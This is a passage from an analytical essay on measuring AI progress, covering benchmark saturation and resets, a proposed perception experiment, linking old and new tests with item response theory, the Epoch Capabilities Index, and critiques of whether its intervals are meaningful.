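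When models approach the maximum score on an old test, progress can seem smaller even before a reset. Obsolete challenges a *New Scientist* article that described GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 on many benchmarks as smaller than GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. GPT-5 had little room to improve on tests where GPT-4 had already scored near the maximum. Epoch AI compared each model with its predecessor on the benchmarks prominent at the time, and found dramatic improvements for both.

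People may also judge AI by the mistakes they see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Google DeepMind researchers, who collected widely shared social media posts about elementary errors by leading models and built the test from similar tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% of its 544 prompts right on a single attempt, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. Someone whose assistant miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph may be unimpressed by a mathematics score, and the experiment on human difficulty suggests that such failures weigh heavily in people's judgments.

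Rapid progress may also feel ordinary because readers distrust benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* points out that the reputational and commercial rewards for high scores tempt developers to game the tests, and in Quanta Magazine Moritz Hardt describes benchmarks as fundamentally broken, though fixable. A reader who assumes that developers train their models to pass the tests would dismiss both a climb to 95% and a fall to 5% after a reset. It is unknown how many readers assume this.

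### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people the same history of AI progress in different forms. The history should be fictional, with invented companies and tests, so that participants don't rely on their existing opinions of ChatGPT. It could cover four years in eight short news items, sent weekly, each reporting half a year of progress. In one version the best system's ability would rise by 15 points a year, and in the other by 30.

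The researchers would assign each participant at random to one of four formats:

- the best score on the current test, with resets left unexplained;
- the same scores, with a sentence at each reset giving one system's results on both tests;
- a single linked line on a scale like that of Ho and colleagues, with the same axes for both paces;
- a list of named tests with the date on which AI solved each one.

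The experimenters would vary three more things independently of the format. Participants would see the same gains arrive in either a few large releases or many small ones. Half would also see examples of the AI failing easy tasks. Separately, half would learn that an independent organisation kept the test questions secret, while the rest would learn that developers could have seen them.

After every item, participants would say whether the best AI had become more capable, less capable or stayed the same since the previous one. This tests the second link, and the correct answer is always "more capable" because ability rises in every period. They would also rate how remarkable the latest news was, which tests the third. The researchers would separately ask how concerned participants were, since the weather study found that people can stop remarking on unusual weather while it still distresses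 them. Three months later, the researchers would ask what the AI had been able to do at the start, to see whether participants had forgotten the old level.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Resets dull people's sense of progress | Unexplained resets get lower ratings than the linked line, and the explanatory sentence removes most of the difference |
| Fallen tests make progress vivid | The list of solved tests gets the highest ratings, and resets do at least as well as the linked line |
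| People get used to any steady change | Ratings decline from week to week by similar amounts in every format |
| Releases are small and frequent | Many small releases get lower ratings than a few large ones in every format |
| Everyday failures outweigh scores | Examples of failure lower the ratings in every format |
| Readers distrust the tests | Secret questions raise the ratings in every format |

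Researchers should average the ratings over all eight weeks, because in any single week one group might be just past a reset and another just short of one. The most informative comparison would be between the two paces, because a reader who rates 15 and 30 points a year the same has missed a real difference, whereas nobody can say how remarkable four years of progress ought to seem. The sawtooth's teeth are equally tall at both paces, so the normalization hypothesis predicts that people who see unexplained resets will miss the difference more often than people who see the linked line. The opposing hypothesis predicts that they will notice tests saturating twice as often.

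The experiment would have to be fairly large. Liu and colleagues found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, and it would be prudent to plan for half that. Detecting a difference of 0.20 between two formats, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold, takes 2 × (2.8/0.2)², or about 390 people per format and roughly 1,600 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.20 in how sensitive two formats make people to pace takes about 780 people for each of the eight combinations of format and pace, or about 6,300 in all. Some participants would drop out over the eight weeks, so the researchers would need to recruit more.

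A cheaper first step would be a single session with about 1,200 people, comparing unexplained resets, explained resets and the linked line at only one pace. That would be enough to test whether people mistake a reset for a loss of ability, but it would leave the third link largely untested because getting used to something takes time.

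## Joining old and new tests on one estimated scale

The linked line in that experiment would need a method, and school examiners worked one out long before AI benchmarks existed. Suppose one group of pupils averages 60% on a mathematics exam and a second group averages 70% on a different exam. The second group may be better at mathematics, or its exam may be easier. If some pupils sat both exams, their results show how much harder one exam is than the other, and an examiner can then compare the pupils who sat only one. Placing scores from different tests on one scale by using people who took both is called linking. Specialists developed item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index, for such comparisons.

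AI systems make better common test-takers than pupils in one respect, because a fixed version of a language model stays the same between tests, while a pupil who takes another exam a year later has learned something in between. Researchers can run the model on a test written years after its release, as long as its developer still offers it.

### Three systems and two tests

Suppose system A took only an old test and scored 50%, system C took only a new test and scored 67%, and system B took both, scoring 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.2, so each gain of about 3.5 points in ability doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers.

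On the old test, A gets one answer right for each one wrong, and B gets four. B's ratio of right to wrong answers is two doublings above A's, so B is 6.9 points ahead of A. On the new test, B gets one answer right for every four wrong, and C gets two right for each one wrong. C's ratio is eight times B's, or three doublings, so C is 10.4 points ahead of B. C is therefore 17.3 points ahead of A, although the two never took the same test.

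B's ratio falls from four on the old test to a quarter on the new one, so the new test is harder by four doublings, or 13.9 points. If we arbitrarily set A's ability at 100, we can calculate all the other values, including the scores we would expect A and C to get on the tests they did not take.

| System | Ability | Old test (difficulty 100) | New test (difficulty 113.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 6% (predicted) |
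| B | 106.9 | 80% | 20% |
| C | 117.3 | 97% (predicted) | 67% |

The predictions make the link testable. If someone ran C on the old test and got 80%, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

A and C are connected only through B, so any error in B's scores carries over to C. If better instructions had raised B's score on the new test from 20% to 30%, C's estimated lead over B would fall from 10.4 points to 7.7, and its lead over A would fall by the same amount.

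A single common system is also not enough to determine the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 0.1, each doubling would take twice as many points, so the same scores would put C 20.8 points ahead of B. A second common system makes it possible to compare the slopes. If A also took the new test and scored 6%, the gap between A and B would be two doublings on both tests, so the slopes would be equal. If A scored 11%, the gap would be one doubling on the new test, so that test would be half as steep as the old one.

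### Fitting 179 models and 38 tests at once

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, and the other scores came from outside sources whose conditions varied. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

The table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks had room for 6,802 scores, but it held only about a fifth of them. To make sure the tests had enough models in common, Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

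They then used the S-shaped formula described earlier to estimate one ability for each model, and one difficulty and one slope for each benchmark, for a total of 255 numbers. A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds. Researchers call such an estimated scale of ability a latent scale.

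The data can't determine two of the 255 numbers. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Multiplying every slope by some factor and dividing every ability and difficulty by the same factor also leaves the scores unchanged. As with a temperature scale, someone has to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues did this by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit of ability therefore multiplies a model's ratio of right to wrong answers on WinoGrande by about 2.7. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The estimates changed little when they used other benchmarks as the reference.

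A single ability estimate for each model predicts scores fairly well when there is enough data. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

### Progress on the linked scale

The fit uses no release dates, so newer models need not come out ahead. Ho and colleagues plotted the abilities against time and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the median rate was 0.54. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 changed the rate more, lowering it to 0.42.

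The longer data also bear on whether rapid progress has come to feel ordinary. On this scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, but Ho and colleagues note that many people found the second step less impressive. Like Interconnects, they suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step seem smaller. They also warn that the comparison is shaky because the early estimates rest on few scores.

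Ho and colleagues checked the scale against a separate measure, the time horizon from the research organisation METR, which is based on how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest. Estimated ability accounted for 85% of the variation (R²) in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. The linked scale thus predicts the time horizon better than most single benchmarks do. However, both measures rise over time, so some correlation between them is to be expected.

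Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace. In the best fit, the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. This narrowly missed their threshold for an acceleration, which they had set at a doubling. Epoch AI's index sped up similarly, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, but this adds little support because the index uses much the same method and data. METR's time horizon is a better check, and its growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

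The break deserves less weight the more often the method finds one when there is none. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data, in which they knew the true pace. Each simulated model took a quarter of 30 benchmarks. When the pace doubled for all models and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

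When the simulated pace stayed constant, the method still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the pace has really doubled in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the method never misses a doubling. It would raise 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. The simulation was also easier than real conditions, because it kept only benchmark scores between 5% and 95%, while real benchmarks include many scores near the floor or ceiling.

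### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

Epoch AI's live index uses the same formula, but in November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which gives a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. A model's published index is the average of its range. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. For example, Epoch AI now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

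Those probabilities concern general ability, so they can mislead a buyer with a particular task in mind. Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics and software engineering. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record 170 for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Epoch AI anchors its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models were about 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

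To qualify for the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after Epoch AI rescales them. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all its scores. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam would have counted towards the four, but its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős would not. The index therefore depends on designers continuing to write tests that the newest models can partly solve. If old tests saturated faster than suitable new ones appeared, the best models would be the hardest to place on the scale.

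The method assumes that a model's scores scatter around the predicted value, and that they scatter less near 0% and 100%. The distribution it uses can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces these with 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of replacement values can matter because a perfect score puts no upper limit on a model's ability. On a test with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99% corresponds to an ability 23 points above the test's difficulty, 99.9% to 35 points, and 99.99% to 46 points. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but a week after Epoch AI announced the new method, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice does affect the index.

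### Keeping the scale steady as tests change

When Epoch AI adds a benchmark or a new result, it estimates everything again and then stretches and shifts the new scale until the two anchors are back at 130 and 150. If *x* is a model's ability on the raw scale, and *s* and *g* are the raw abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the published value is

130 + 20 × (*x* − *s*)/(*g* − *s*).

This keeps the scale in place but leaves the other models free to move.

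The formula also shows why the scale becomes harder to hold steady as models improve. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 174, ahead of the previous record of 169 from GPT-6 Astra. A score of 174 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 2.2 times the distance between the anchors. If new data raised GPT-5's estimated raw ability enough to widen the raw gap between the anchors by 5%, and left all other raw abilities unchanged, Claude Fable 5.2 would fall by about two points and a future model at 200 would fall by more than three. New results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, could therefore lower the scores of much later models.

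GPT-6 Astra's published value rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 by November. At the recent pace for reasoning models, that is more than two months of progress. Epoch AI says that the Bayesian method changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so new benchmark results may explain part of the rise.

Epoch AI says it may revisit its choice of anchors as it adds models and benchmarks. This would be a form of rebasing, though much milder than changing the tests in the Artificial Analysis index. If the data stayed the same, moving the anchors would stretch or shift the whole scale evenly. The order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them would not change, and Epoch AI could redraw the entire history.

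### Too few models in common

The quality of a link between two tests depends on the models scored on both, and the repeated replacement of tests keeps the number of such models low. Developers stop reporting scores on saturated tests, and few people run a new test on models that are several generations old. Scores are therefore not missing at random, since most come from models and tests of the same period and fairly few connect older models and tests to newer ones.

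The size of the problem depends on how noisy the scores are. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate ability scale to study the price of AI services, using 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Only about 8% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. The typical gap between actual and predicted scores was 0.449, measured in the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On a test with a slope of 0.2, that equals 2.2 index points. A link through one common model compares two noisy scores, so its typical error would be about 3.2 points, or two and a half months of progress at 15 points a year. With ten common models, the error would shrink to about one point, provided that the slopes are known and the errors are independent.

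The errors are probably not independent, because models from the same company tend to share strengths. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better on programming than their general ability predicts. If they were nearly all of the models that took both tests, a new test with a lot of programming would look easier than it is.

Ho and colleagues found that when they included models with fewer scores, the overall picture stayed similar but more models received implausibly high or low abilities. Zhu instead chose in advance which tests would join the two eras. A link test needed at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and ten from later ones, and it had to separate the later models clearly. Only ten of the 64 benchmarks met these conditions. Zhu estimated the scale from these ten first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while placing everything else, so a recent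 test with few scores can't distort the scale, but any fault in the ten link tests affects all the other estimates.

Three of the ten link tests are already saturated by Zhu's definition, which requires at least half of the top tenth of models to score within five percentage points of the maximum. They are HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which test competition mathematics. None of the other 61 benchmarks meets this definition. The three tests can still place 2024 models on the scale, but they provide little information about 2027 models, so future links will need other tests.

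The link tests also depend more on scores reported by developers, who have a reason to publish the flattering ones. Developers reported 40% of the scores on the ten link tests, compared with 19% on the others. Epoch AI tries to counter selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by fitting recent benchmarks in two sets, those on which a major developer had published a result and those on which none had. Models were estimated to be 0.12 units more capable on the first set, a gap equal to between two and three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of a similar size, so the difference may be due to chance, but with about 20 benchmarks the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

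### New tests that almost every model fails

Replacement benchmarks often begin with every score near zero, on the flat part of the S-curve, where it is hard to estimate a test's difficulty from its scores. If a test's difficulty is 30 points above the best model's ability and its slope is 0.2, that model's expected score is 0.25%. The expected score is the same if the difficulty is 60 points above and the slope is 0.1. Until some model reaches the steep part of the curve, analysts can't use the scores to distinguish these two tests.

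When scores are near zero, small accidents also have a large effect on the estimated difficulty. When FrontierMath Tier 4 was new, a model scored 2% if it solved one of the 48 private problems and 6% if it solved three. With a slope of 0.2, those scores place the test 19 and 13.5 points above the model. The two extra problems therefore change the estimated difficulty by almost six points, or more than four months of progress at 15 points a year. Technical errors like those in Grok 4's run could easily cause such a difference.

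Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The tests with the highest estimated difficulties also had the widest error ranges. Owen, whose earlier study they cite, had a similar problem forecasting scores, which is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve.

Overestimating a test's difficulty can also distort the estimates of models' abilities. The first model to do well on the test would seem to have improved enormously. As more models took the test, its estimated difficulty would fall, and so would the first model's estimated ability. A tracker that looked for accelerations in the newest data would therefore be most prone to error just when models began to do well on a new benchmark. Using many benchmarks would reduce the error, because each model's results on other tests also affect its estimated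 ability.

Partial credit can keep a nearly full test useful, and it can also help with tests that almost every agent fails. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, including Harvey AI's benchmark of legal work. An agent passes a task on the legal benchmark only if it passes every one of several dozen or more checks. Only 0.17% of attempts did, so almost every agent scores near zero. On average, however, attempts passed 29% of the checks, which is well within the range where differences between agents show. The order of the agents was almost the same under both rules. Using the share of checks passed would therefore let a linked scale place this test far more precisely without any new runs.

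### Whether separate scales agree

If the linked scale measures something real, a scale that other researchers build from different tests should rank the models in a similar order. Messier allows such a comparison. Ho and colleagues use one average score per benchmark because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They admit that this makes the weights arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect count it twice. Krsteski and colleagues instead use the results of individual attempts on 11,891 tasks. They also simplify the formula by giving every task the same slope, so tasks differ only in difficulty. For each model on each benchmark, they keep the results from the connecting software with which it did best.

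They then compared the resulting order with Epoch AI's for the 74 models on both scales. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84 for general ability, 0.85 for programming (56 models) and 0.84 for mathematics (63 models).

These figures are less impressive than they look, because newer models are usually better and even a crude measure would put them in roughly the right order. On Zhu's scale, ability has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Ranking models by release date alone would therefore match Zhu's scale about as well as Messier matches Epoch AI's. Messier and Epoch AI's scale also share some data, since Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified and several other benchmarks that are in Messier.

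Messier's task-level data have a weighting problem of their own. Two benchmarks of function calling, in which a model has to choose the right software tool and use it correctly, account for about a quarter of the records. The best agents have nearly saturated both. An estimate that counts every attempt equally therefore gives a lot of weight to these tests, which do little to distinguish the leading models.

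Zhu's scale agrees more closely with Epoch AI's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models. But Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch AI's own collection, so the comparison mainly shows that two ways of fitting similar data rank the models similarly, and it can't show that the data are sound.

Agreement among the link tests is a more demanding check, because each test ranks the models separately. The median rank correlation between pairs of Zhu's ten link tests was 0.81. The weak correlations were all between GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and older tests of knowledge. Zhu suggests that GSM8K may measure a partly different ability. If so, a model's place on the scale depends somewhat on which of these tests it took. Zhu also estimated abilities from individual questions on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation between these estimates and the main scale was 0.73,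 but for a set of chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so a model's general ability barely predicts how well it solves them.

### One number or several

Krsteski and colleagues tested how well one ranking can represent many. They ranked the models separately on each benchmark and found that a single common pattern explained only 25% to 34% of the variation, depending on how many models a benchmark needed for inclusion. They had to fill in missing ranks with average ranks, which probably made the common pattern look weaker than it is. When they combined the benchmarks into five groups, such as programming and office work, the common pattern explained 55%.

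The limits of a single scale are clearest when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to random guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. No single ability score can rank people and models correctly on both tests. In the summer of 2026 another group of researchers therefore extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four skills and added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The four skills are abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and performance on older question-and-answer tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did. It placed the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge, but below every group except average people on abstract reasoning.

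The four-skill version needs more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits gave different answers until the researchers added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at everything, and assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the one before it. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic work. The second assumption is reasonable for a forecast, but it is a drawback when measuring whether progress has slowed, because it builds part of the answer into the scale. Overlap was again a problem because nobody had run the newest models on the tests that mainly define the fourth skill, so the apparent human lead there is only a lead over older models.

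### The same order with different gaps

Scales can rank models in almost exactly the same order and still differ in the distances between them. Zhu found this while checking whether the ten link tests could be trusted. If a model's training data included a test's questions, the model would do better on that test than its ability predicts. Zhu therefore looked for tests on which models of the same ability performed differently if they were released in different years. This happened on six of the nine link tests with enough data: MMLU, WinoGrande, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, GSM8K and the science questions of the ARC Challenge. Leaked questions would explain this, although models from different years differ in other ways too. WinoGrande is also the test that Ho and colleagues used to fix their scale.

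Zhu then removed the six tests and estimated the scale again. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But Zhu had built the scale to calculate how fast the price of a given level of ability was falling, which depends on the distances between models. With all ten link tests, and treating the estimated abilities as exact, the calculated fall was about 59% a year, compared with about 32% without the six suspect tests.

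The effect was smaller under the method Zhu had chosen before seeing the results, which allows for uncertainty in the abilities. With that method, the estimated annual price decline went from about 40% to about 29%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Still, one estimate of the price decline fell by almost half even though the rankings matched almost perfectly. Claims about the speed of AI progress also depend on the gaps between models. The gain of 0.55 units a year and the near doubling of the pace in April 2024 could both change if those gaps changed, even if every model kept its place in the ranking.

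## Whether equal steps on a linked scale mean equal gains

The distances between models on a linked scale depend on which tests go into it, as Zhu found, and on the formula that converts scores into abilities. More data would only partly remove the dependence on the formula.

A linked line has no sawtooth drops, so readers look at its slope instead. The slope shows the pace of progress only if ten points stand for the same gain everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that on its index, at least in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, which also appeared on LessWrong as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. The essay argues that current methods can rank AI systems but can't measure the distances between them.

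### Order, intervals and ratios

*On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* describes the standard classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only a rank order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may be a second ahead of the runner-up and the runner-up a minute ahead of the next runner. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value twice another.

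Epoch AI's index is not a ratio scale. GPT-5's 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the same models score 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the researchers chose the zero of each scale for convenience.

It is harder to decide whether the index is an interval scale. Moving the zero or changing the unit preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but other changes to the scale can alter them while keeping the scores in the same order. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose three systems are spaced ten points apart and the weakest has a time horizon of 10 minutes. At that rate, the others have horizons of about 40 and 160 minutes. The two steps are equal on the index, but the first adds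 about 30 minutes and the second about 120.

Both scales put the three systems in the same order, but benchmark scores can't show which scale has the right distances between them. Lewis describes the index's shallow straight line and the steep upward curve of time horizons as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

### The curve that sets the distances

The S-shaped formula determines how much ability a given rise in score represents. Under that formula, on a test with a slope of 0.2, going from 50% to 84% and going from 95% to 99% each require a gain of about 8.3 points of ability. If scores instead rose in a straight line, as steeply as the S-curve does at 50%, the first rise would require 6.8 points and the second only 0.8.

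The available scores are not enough to tell which shape is right. Ho and colleagues fitted both, and the straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve for 86.4%.

The choice of curve matters little in the middle of a test's range. In the earlier example of three systems and two tests, C's lead over B was 1.5 times B's lead over A, and it would be 1.6 times with straight lines of equal steepness. The shapes differ most near the floor and the ceiling, where scores are also least reliable. Chess had the same problem with its Elo ratings, which originally used a different curve. Lewis notes that chess switched to the curve Epoch AI uses because weaker players were beating stronger ones more often than the old curve predicted. Few AI benchmarks have enough reliable scores near the extremes for a similar check.

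Lewis considers the choice between such curves a relatively minor problem. Replacing each model's index value with its rank, counting up from 1 for the weakest, gives a very similar chart, because the correlation between values and ranks is about 0.97. The overall pattern therefore depends little on the exact distances between index values.

However, a correlation of 0.97 is almost no evidence about whether progress has sped up. If the models in the top half of the ranking were spaced twice as far apart as those in the bottom half, the correlation between values and ranks would still be about 0.99. Ranks are also a poor measure of pace because they depend on how companies schedule releases. A company that released one big improvement as a hundred small versions would raise the top rank by a hundred instead of one.

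Lewis has a stronger objection to the assumption that all tests follow the same curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks should all rise with general ability in the same way. Some methods, such as Mokken scaling, drop the assumption and give each test its own curve. They can still rank the models, but they don't fix the distances between them, because any stretching of the scale that keeps the order fits the scores equally well.

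Researchers could instead use only tests with the same slope. A given step in ability would then multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor on every test, which would give the step a definite meaning. But the scale would measure the odds of answering test questions correctly, and a skill such as mathematics need not grow in proportion to those odds.

Epoch AI's index is in between, because it lets the slope differ from benchmark to benchmark. A ten-point gain multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about eight on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML.

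### Tests shaped by the systems they measure

Lewis's second main argument is that tests depend on the systems they measure. Designers want a new benchmark to separate the best current models. If those models are close together, a useful benchmark has to be steep, so that it is sensitive to small differences.

Suppose a new test appears every year, and during that year the best score on it rises from 20% to 80%. On a test with a slope of 0.2, this takes a gain of 13.9 points on the linked scale. If each test is twice as steep as the one before, the same rise in score takes half the gain in ability each time.

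| Year | Best score on the new test | Gain if all slopes are 0.2 | Gain if slopes are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% to 80% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 20% to 80% | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 20% to 80% | 13.9 | 3.5 |

In the last column, progress is stalling. An analyst who assumed that the tests were equally steep would still draw a straight line, because the published scores are the same in both cases. Conversely, if designers made each test shallower than the last, a real acceleration could look like steady progress.

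Epoch AI doesn't assume equal slopes, and Lewis concedes that its method can tell steady progress from stalling progress as long as all tests follow the same curve. The evidence comes from systems tested on more than one benchmark. For example, the best system from the end of year 2 should score 98.5% on the first test if progress was steady, but 94% if progress was stalling.

This difference appears near the ceiling, where the shape of the curve is least certain. If 4% of the first test's answer key were wrong and nobody knew, the steadily improving system would score about 94.5%, almost the same as the stalling one. A few unusually hard questions in the first test could have a similar effect. The comparison is also often impossible because developers stop running new models on old tests.

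Lewis looked for signs of such a pattern in Epoch AI's estimates and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Without the penalty that Epoch AI's method put on extreme values, they are about twice as steep. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared around the same time as the first reasoning models, which are particularly good at these tasks. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could therefore come from a change in what the index measures.

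Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The new tests may really be steeper, in which case the method would have allowed for it correctly. Or the older tests may only look shallow because most results come from fairly recent models, whose scores on much easier tests are near the ceiling. A useful check would be to estimate each model's ability only from benchmarks older than the model, since nobody could have designed those around it. If the speed-up mostly disappeared, Lewis's explanation would be much more likely.

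Steeper tests also create a theoretical puzzle, which Lewis credits to Joel Michell, a critic of measurement in psychology. If a test were perfectly sharp, every system below some level of ability would fail it and every system above would pass. A set of such tests would rank the systems but not show how far apart they are, because distances come from scores between a clear fail and a clear pass. It seems odd that a scale should lose its intervals as its tests become more precise. Lewis's partial answer is that a perfectly sharp test may not be a better one, since a pass or fail carries less information than a graded score.

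### Why a slope needs a unit

A score on a collection of tasks has no natural unit, so the slope of progress would be hard to interpret even on a single test that never changed. Suppose one technique solves 60 of a mathematics benchmark's 300 problems. A model that learns the technique gains 20 percentage points. If the designer had included only 15 such problems among the 300, the same model would have gained five points.

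Some measurements avoid this problem because their units have a meaning outside the test. An hour is the same length whatever task fills it, and a chess player's ability is closely tied to winning games. But a good unit isn't enough if it measures the wrong thing. Running speed has a good unit and helps in football, but, as Lewis points out, a footballer who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better player.

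Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem only if their distortions are independent. Designers tend to choose similar subjects at similar times, and they all look for tasks that current models do poorly on. Twenty benchmarks that show the same jump may therefore provide only a few independent observations.

### When the tests change subject

The tasks have also changed. GSM8K, from 2021, consists of school arithmetic problems that take a few steps. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis added to its Intelligence Index in September 2026, consists of long business projects. A scale that runs from 2021 to 2026 has to link such different tests through the systems in between. The mix of tests also keeps changing. In June 2026 Epoch AI took on nine benchmarks in areas such as cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics. In July it began tracking 13 more and added seven of them to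 its index.

There is some evidence that old and new tests measure different skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), discussed in the previous section, treats older question answering and work on long tasks as separate skills. The eight benchmarks that measure the question-answering skill most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so no current leading model has scores on them that would link them directly to the newest tests.

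The following invented example shows how this could distort a linked line. Systems P, Q and R came out in that order. P and Q took question-answering tests, and Q and R took tests of long projects. The numbers are ability gains in points.

| | From P to Q | From Q to R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Long projects | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Average of the two skills | 6 | 10 | 16 |
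| Linked line | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The linked line rises by 30 points, although neither skill improved by more than 22. The line's first step reflects question answering and its second reflects long projects, and in each period the tests cover the skill that was improving faster. This could happen in practice because designers stop testing skills on which scores have stopped rising. Running P on the project tests and R on the question-answering tests would bring the line closer to the average of the two skills.

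Long projects arguably matter more than quiz questions now that AI systems can attempt them, which is a good reason to give them more weight in an index used for choosing a model. But the index's line then shows progress on whatever its publishers considered important at the time, and its slope no longer describes the growth of one fixed ability.

Intelligence tests for people raise similar questions. Publishers periodically update them and reset the average score to 100, which hides any change between generations. Later generations tended to score higher when they took older versions. Psychologists have long debated whether people had become more intelligent or just better at the kinds of tasks tested.

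Lewis considers school testing the closest parallel to Epoch AI's index, because examiners link tests for different ages to follow children's progress over many years. Depending on the method, children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school, and there is little evidence about which is right. Examiners also have hundreds of questions answered by thousands of pupils, while Lewis estimates that Epoch AI has data on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

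### What survives the objections

None of this casts much doubt on the ranking of models. The separate scales compared in the previous section give broadly the same order, and that order doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. But getting the same order doesn't make the distances between models reliable, as Zhu's results show.

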